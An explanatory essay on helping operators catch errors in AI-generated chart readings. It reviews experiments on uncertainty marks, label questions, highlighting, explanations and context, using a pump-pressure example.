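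The format works even if the system describes steps it didn't take to reach its answer, as vision-language models may do. The operator only needs to know whether the blue line ends at 5.0 bar, and can check that on the chart.

Giving the values before the conclusion also exposes errors in reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, miscounted the Asian countries with slower internet than South Korea. Readers could find the mistake by checking its list of speeds, whereas with only the total they would have had to redo the count from the chart.

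The longer format takes more time to read. At five extra seconds each, 500 reports would take another 42 minutes. The DroneWorld assistant saved time by shortening alerts that listeners already expected, but a shorter report also leaves out details that would expose an error. A reasonable compromise is to use one line for routine reports and the full format when someone may shut down a pump because of the report. The full format is based on how compound errors arise, but a trial is needed to show how many more of them it helps people catch.

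### Reporting what is unclear

Sometimes the system is right to report that part of the chart can't be read. If a pop-up window hides the last 15 minutes, the system could write "The blue line reaches 4.5 bar at 10:45, and a window covers the rest." The operator then knows which value is missing. A general warning such as "Readings may be inaccurate" would be true of any chart, so it gives the operator no reason to check this one.

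Vision-language models rarely volunteered such warnings in the tests on damaged chart images. Warnings about pop-up windows are easier to provide, because the software that draws the screen has a record of which windows overlap and could add the warning without relying on the model.

Developers' guidelines cover uncertainty in general terms. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec's first version, from 2024, included "Express uncertainty" and "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. These defaults don't specify how doubtful a reading has to be before the model mentions it.

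The threshold for marking a report as uncertain determines whether warnings are useful. Suppose 25 of 500 reports are false, and a check takes ten seconds and catches 90% of errors. The system marks 50 reports as uncertain, and 15 of those are false.

| Reports the operator checks | Time | False reports caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 83 minutes | 22.5 |
| The 50 marked as uncertain | 8 minutes | 13.5 |
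| 50 chosen at random | 8 minutes | 2.25 |

The marks make each check six times as productive. If the system marked all 500 reports, the marks would be no better than choosing at random. But marks can do harm if an operator who used to check every report now checks only the marked ones. That operator will catch 54% of the errors instead of 90%, because ten false reports have no mark.

If a system gives percentages, they have to be accurate too. A system is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the statements it rates as 80% certain are true. An uncalibrated system could rate every reading as 95% certain and still misread most scatterplots. The operator also has to see the rating before relying on the reading. In *LCAM*, a conceptual framework for judging conversational AI, Reani and Tian (2026) ask whether caveats are visible when people are likely to rely on a system. A mark beside "4.0 bar"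 passes that test, unlike a note in the user manual.

Some evidence suggests that stated uncertainty changes what people do. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the statistics chatbot that always sounded unsure, although the effects on learning were mixed. Other experiments displayed uncertainty together with other information. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews one in which people planning a mission with helicopters and drones had better situation awareness when symbols showed the system's reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainties. The benefit may have come from all the symbols or from the reasons alone.

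### Asking about labels and correcting them

If two lines on a chart are nearly the same colour, the system can ask the operator to identify them: "One blue line ends at 4.0 bar and the other at 5.0. Which is pump A?" This is better than asking "Pump A ended at 5.0 bar, is that right?", because an operator in a hurry can say yes to that without looking at the chart.

Asking the operator about a label saves time on average if the chance that the label is wrong, multiplied by the time a wrong label would waste, exceeds the time it takes to answer. Suppose answering takes 15 seconds and the operator always answers correctly. If a wrong label wastes ten minutes, the system should ask when the chance of a wrong label is above 2.5% (15/600). If a wrong label wastes five hours, the threshold drops below 0.1%.

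*Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026) also recommends asking over assuming. The study tested a voice assistant that asks people about their daily schedule, and participants disliked being asked the same question again. One was asked roughly three times about a fixed schedule they had already given, and another said that "humans don't ask things twice". A system that asks which line is pump A should therefore keep the answer for the next chart, as long as the colours haven't changed.

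When an operator corrects a label, the system should reread the values, because it may have misread them too. For the compound error above, a full correction would be "The blue line is pump A, not pump B, and it ended at 4.0 bar, not 5.0." Giving the old and new versions together also helps colleagues who may still be acting on the first report.

### Highlighting lines and showing values

A display can make it easier to compare a report with a chart by highlighting the line the report describes. When readers of data stories pointed at a sentence, highlighting the relevant part of the chart may have helped them catch false text, though most still missed it.

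Highlighting the whole path the system followed on a chart can reveal a misreading that marking only the ends would hide. Suppose the system follows A's line down to the crossing and then continues along B's, a single slip that can produce "Pump B fell from 6.0 to 5.0". If the display puts a dot at each end of this path, both dots will sit on real lines and the second will be next to the label "Pump B", so nothing will look wrong. If the display highlights the whole path, the operator will see it turn from the falling line onto the flat one halfway across the chart.

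Dots are enough to reveal a simpler misreading. If the system reads the end of pump A's line as 4.5 bar, a dot drawn at 4.5 will appear above the line, and the operator can see the gap without reading the axis.

Printing numbers beside the lines is also useful, especially if they come from the pump's data log, which makes them an independent check. Numbers that the model extracted from the image may repeat its misreading and make it look more official. If the log is available, it would make sense to give it to the model too, so that it doesn't have to read the line. The model could still take its numbers from the wrong pump's column, so the label would still need checking.

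Highlighting has backfired in experiments with *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that an image classifier had labelled wrongly. The workers were told the correct label and asked to pick the classifier's wrong one from five options. Those who also saw five saliency maps guessed less accurately than those who saw none, although they should have guessed better if the maps explained how the classifier worked.

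They guessed worse. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.81 without the maps and 0.73 with them. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs for both conditions and kept the two groups of workers separate, and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The effect depended on the classifier's mistake:

| Likely cause of the wrong label | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The object looked like something else | 84% | 66% |
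| The background suggested something else | 59% | 41% |
| The classifier labelled another object in the photograph | 71% | 74% |
| The classifier used only part of the object | 52% | 57% |

These figures are from the second experiment and leave out six photographs whose official label may have been wrong. The two falls were statistically significant and the two small rises weren't. One possible explanation is that the other four options were random labels, so a worker without maps could often succeed by choosing the label that best matched the object. The maps may have distracted people from this strategy.

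These experiments don't show that highlighting makes people miss errors, because every worker knew the label was wrong. A saliency map is also meant to explain why a classifier gave its answer, which is harder than highlighting the line that the report is about. The maps also did no clear harm when the classifier had labelled another object in the photograph, the error most like confusing pump A with pump B.

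### The landing-task experiments

In the experiments so far, people read a description or explained an error. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, gave participants charts and an AI's verdict and asked them to decide, as commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, whether to land a probe or abort. The task had no time limit.

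Each participant saw six charts of the proposed landing: speed against altitude, heating rate, total heat load, acceleration, the landing position and the confidence in the landing. Shading showed which values were safe, risky or dangerous. Participants made a decision, saw whether the AI agreed and then made a final decision. The AI's advice on each landing was fixed in advance and was the same for every participant.

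The researchers showed some participants nothing before the charts and others three screens of context, on the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some of those who saw the screens also had to answer a question about each one, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Separately, half of all participants had to rate each of the six charts "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe".

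Two experiments each had 90 participants, who judged ten landings each. In the first, the AI was always right. Before seeing its verdict, participants without context agreed with it on 60–85% of landings, and those with context on 80–95%. After seeing it, both groups agreed with it on about 90%. Following the AI had made up for the missing context, so the final decisions alone would have made context look unnecessary.

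In the second experiment, the AI was right on only 60% of landings and failed in particular weather conditions. This time context made a difference. As participants got more of it, their final agreement with the AI's wrong verdicts fell towards 40% (p = 0.0006), while their agreement with its correct verdicts rose towards 100%. These effects partly cancelled out, so total agreement didn't change significantly, and measuring only how often people followed the AI could have hidden the benefit entirely.

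Participants with context still accepted about four in ten wrong verdicts, even though the study's design made these easier to reject than typical misreadings. The researchers built the AI's errors so that novices could detect them, and one of the context screens showed the weather, which determined when the AI failed. Participants with context also judged whether conditions were safe before they saw the charts, then learned the AI's judgment of the conditions, which was always correct. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra advice.

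For the pump operator, comparable context might be a maintenance log or a list of which valves are open. A log showing that someone had just switched pump A off would help the operator check the claim "Pump A rose", but a log showing only that pump A had been serviced last week would not.

### Context compared with explanations

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) used the same task to compare context with a one-sentence explanation of the AI's verdict. One explanation was that heating looked risky and the acceleration and landing figures looked particularly bad. The comparison involved 180 people and an AI that was right 60% of the time.

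Explanations of this kind show people which charts to check, much as a pump report can show them which line to look at. When the AI was wrong, its explanation cited two or three charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its verdict, so a participant who looked at those charts had a good chance of seeing the problem.

Participants made the right final decision about 70% of the time when they had neither context nor an explanation, and about 80% of the time when they had either or both. The improvement was significant with context, with an explanation and with both, and these three conditions did not differ significantly from one another. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 60% of the time.

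These results allow a rough estimate of how often people rejected good advice. If participants with help were right 80% of the time and accepted 40% of the wrong verdicts, the share of correct verdicts they accepted was

(0.80 − 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.60 = 93%

Participants with help caught about 60% of the AI's errors and rejected about 7% of its correct verdicts. If participants without help accepted correct verdicts just as often, they must have caught about 35% of the errors. The true figure was probably a little higher, because they were somewhat worse at recognising correct verdicts.

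Context and explanations led to similar scores, but people used them differently. Participants who had only the explanation switched to the AI's decision slightly more often, while those with context were better at working out when the AI failed. Knowing when the AI fails could help people judge its next verdict, whereas an explanation covers only the current one. However, the groups with no help and with context came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not assign people to all four groups at the same time.

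Rating each chart added most of the extra time. The reported times are hard to use, though, because the paper gives an average of roughly three seconds for participants with neither context nor an explanation, which seems far too short to examine six charts and make two decisions. It is also unclear how much the ratings helped, because the statistical results include a significant effect of rating charts on accuracy (p = 0.014), but the text describes only the effect of context and explanations as significant.

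Most AI users would probably do worse than these participants, who had to get five of six practice landings right to take part in the main task. That requirement excluded people who struggled to read the charts.

### Asking for the user's own reading first

An operator who reads the chart before seeing the AI's report has their own reading to compare with the report. The software could also make the comparison, so that the operator doesn't have to spot the difference alone. If the operator enters 4.0 bar for pump A and the system reports 5.0, the display can show both numbers in red.

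The landing experiments don't show whether deciding before seeing the AI's verdict helps, because every group did so. Testing this would require another group that saw the verdict first. The experiments do show that deciding first isn't enough to stop people from accepting wrong verdicts. Some participants will have made the same mistake as the AI to begin with, and they need better charts or training. Others will have abandoned a correct answer, and they need a reason to stand by their own reading.

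Answering first also removes much of the reason for having the report. If a reading takes ten seconds, reading all 500 charts takes 83 minutes, as long as checking every report. A faster option is to ask for the operator's reading first on a random tenth of the charts. This takes about eight minutes and gives an estimate of the system's error rate that includes errors the operator would otherwise miss. The estimate will be rough. If 5% of reports are false, a sample of 50 has an 8% chance of containing no errors (0.95⁵⁰).

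### When the explanation is a chart too

Many explanations of AI systems are charts, which people can also misread. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this in *Explanation Navigator*, using a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One kind of chart used bars to show how much each factor, such as the share of payments made on time, had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Another used curves to show how the score would change if only one factor changed.

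In interviews, nine people with no machine learning training read the charts correctly when the charts contained the answer. When the charts didn't, the participants usually made one up. All nine judged a factor's importance from the size or shape of its curve. But a curve shows how the score would change if the factor changed, not how much the factor contributed to the current score.

Giving people more charts didn't reliably correct their misreadings. One participant drew an unsupported conclusion from a curve, saw that a bar chart seemed consistent with it, and took this as proof that the curve could answer the question. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying a suitable chart didn't solve the problem either, because it never told people that the first chart couldn't support their conclusion.

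Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that explained what a chart couldn't show, and tested two versions of it online with 316 people. One version gave only the explanation, and the other also supplied a chart that answered the question. Each person studied one kind of chart for two applicants, with either a brief note or one of the chatbots. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without a chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

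| | Brief note | Chatbot that explains limits | Chatbot that also supplies another chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions recognised, bar charts | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Average session | 10.1 minutes | 15.7 minutes | 16.2 minutes |

People got better at telling which questions the chart could answer. If they had just chosen "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on the questions that the chart did answer. Instead, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% with the note to 80.4% with the second chatbot for the bar charts, and it rose for the curves too. Both chatbots required at least five questions about each applicant, and some of the improvement over the note probably came from this extra practice. Practice can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbots, because their sessions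 took nearly the same time.

The same approach could prevent the common error of adding a cause that the chart doesn't show. If an operator asks whether pump A has a leak, the system could answer, "This chart shows pressure but not flow, so it can't show whether there is a leak. The flow log may help." This corrects the operator's assumption about the chart and directs them to better evidence.

Even with the better chatbot, people failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions. An explanation that takes six extra minutes to learn may be worthwhile for someone who will read similar charts for years, but probably not for someone who will read only one.

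### Showing people what the system believes

A more direct approach is to let people inspect and correct the system's interpretation. In Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' study, 16 people described their day to the voice assistant, and its software turned each conversation into a graph of events, places and free time. The researchers then showed each participant the graph, a written summary and a record of the assistant's decisions.

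Seeing the system's interpretation as a graph let participants check it, and they found many errors, including some they hadn't noticed while talking. One participant had said that they began studying at 2 pm, but the graph showed free time from 2 to 6. The graph also showed one participant's "office" and "workplace" as different places, an identification error that could easily have stayed hidden in a fluent conversation.

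But people didn't always object to the errors they saw. The researchers divided the interviews into 221 statements and coded 13 of them as showing tolerance for the errors that remained. In another 20, participants described what a better system would do. Because these counts are of statements rather than people, the 13 could have come from a few participants or from most of them.

Conditions for finding errors were unusually good, because participants were experts on their own day and the researchers asked them to look for mistakes. The stakes were low, since the assistant was only looking for a good time to suggest a walk, so tolerating a misplaced dinner may be sensible. An operator takes a bigger risk by accepting a wrong pump label because the rest of the report looks right.

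Jayasiriwardene and colleagues suggest that the assistant repeat its understanding in a sentence and ask whether that is right. They don't recommend showing the full graph to everyday users, because managing it would be too much work. A summary takes less effort, but it can leave out the detail that is wrong. "Pump B has lost pressure, is that right?" wouldn't reveal that the system had also read 5.0 instead of 4.0. For a report on a chart, the question should include the line, the label and the value.

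### Awareness and workload

Every remedy here gives the user something more to read or do, so it could take attention away from checking. Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for this trade-off in their review of 17 experiments on *transparency*, which here means showing people what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The experiments covered military drones, self-driving cars, air traffic control, nuclear plants and similar settings.

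Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, with mixed results. People supervising drones had better awareness when they could see each drone's flight path and capabilities. But in another experiment, people monitoring a robot were no more aware when it added the purpose of a turn ("in order to avoid a collision") to a message that already mentioned the obstacle. The results likely differed because the flight path was new information, while most people could guess why a robot would turn away from an obstacle.

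Workload rose in only two experiments. In one, people looked at the display for longer. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction. That is encouraging, but an unchanged workload could also mean that people ignored the new information. The evidence is stronger when awareness or performance also improved, as it did for the drone supervisors, whose workload fell.

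The landing experiments fit this pattern less well. With the unreliable AI, participants who had context reported more effort and mental demand, although their frustration didn't change significantly. They had three more screens to study and an extra judgment to make, whereas several experiments in the review only added symbols or text to an existing display. A highlighted line on the pump chart would probably take less effort than a second chart, and much less than asking the operator for a reading each time.

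How the information fits into the main display may matter as much as the amount. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators responded faster and detected problems better when they had feedback about individual pieces of equipment, some of it beside the equipment's symbol on the screen. When automation ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities, operators detected fewer problems and verified less information than without those displays. The experiments differed in their automation as well as their displays, so the results can't be attributed to the location of the information alone. But they are a reason to put "pump A, 4.0 bar" beside the end of the blue line and not in another window, where the operator would have to look away from the chart.

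Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts rather than people who do these jobs, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The results also depended on how researchers measured awareness. In one experiment, transparency improved scores when people answered questions about the situation during a pause, but not when they rated their own awareness. A trial of highlighted lines or separate labels should therefore count the false reports that people catch and the true ones they reject, because users who feel better informed may not be catching more errors.
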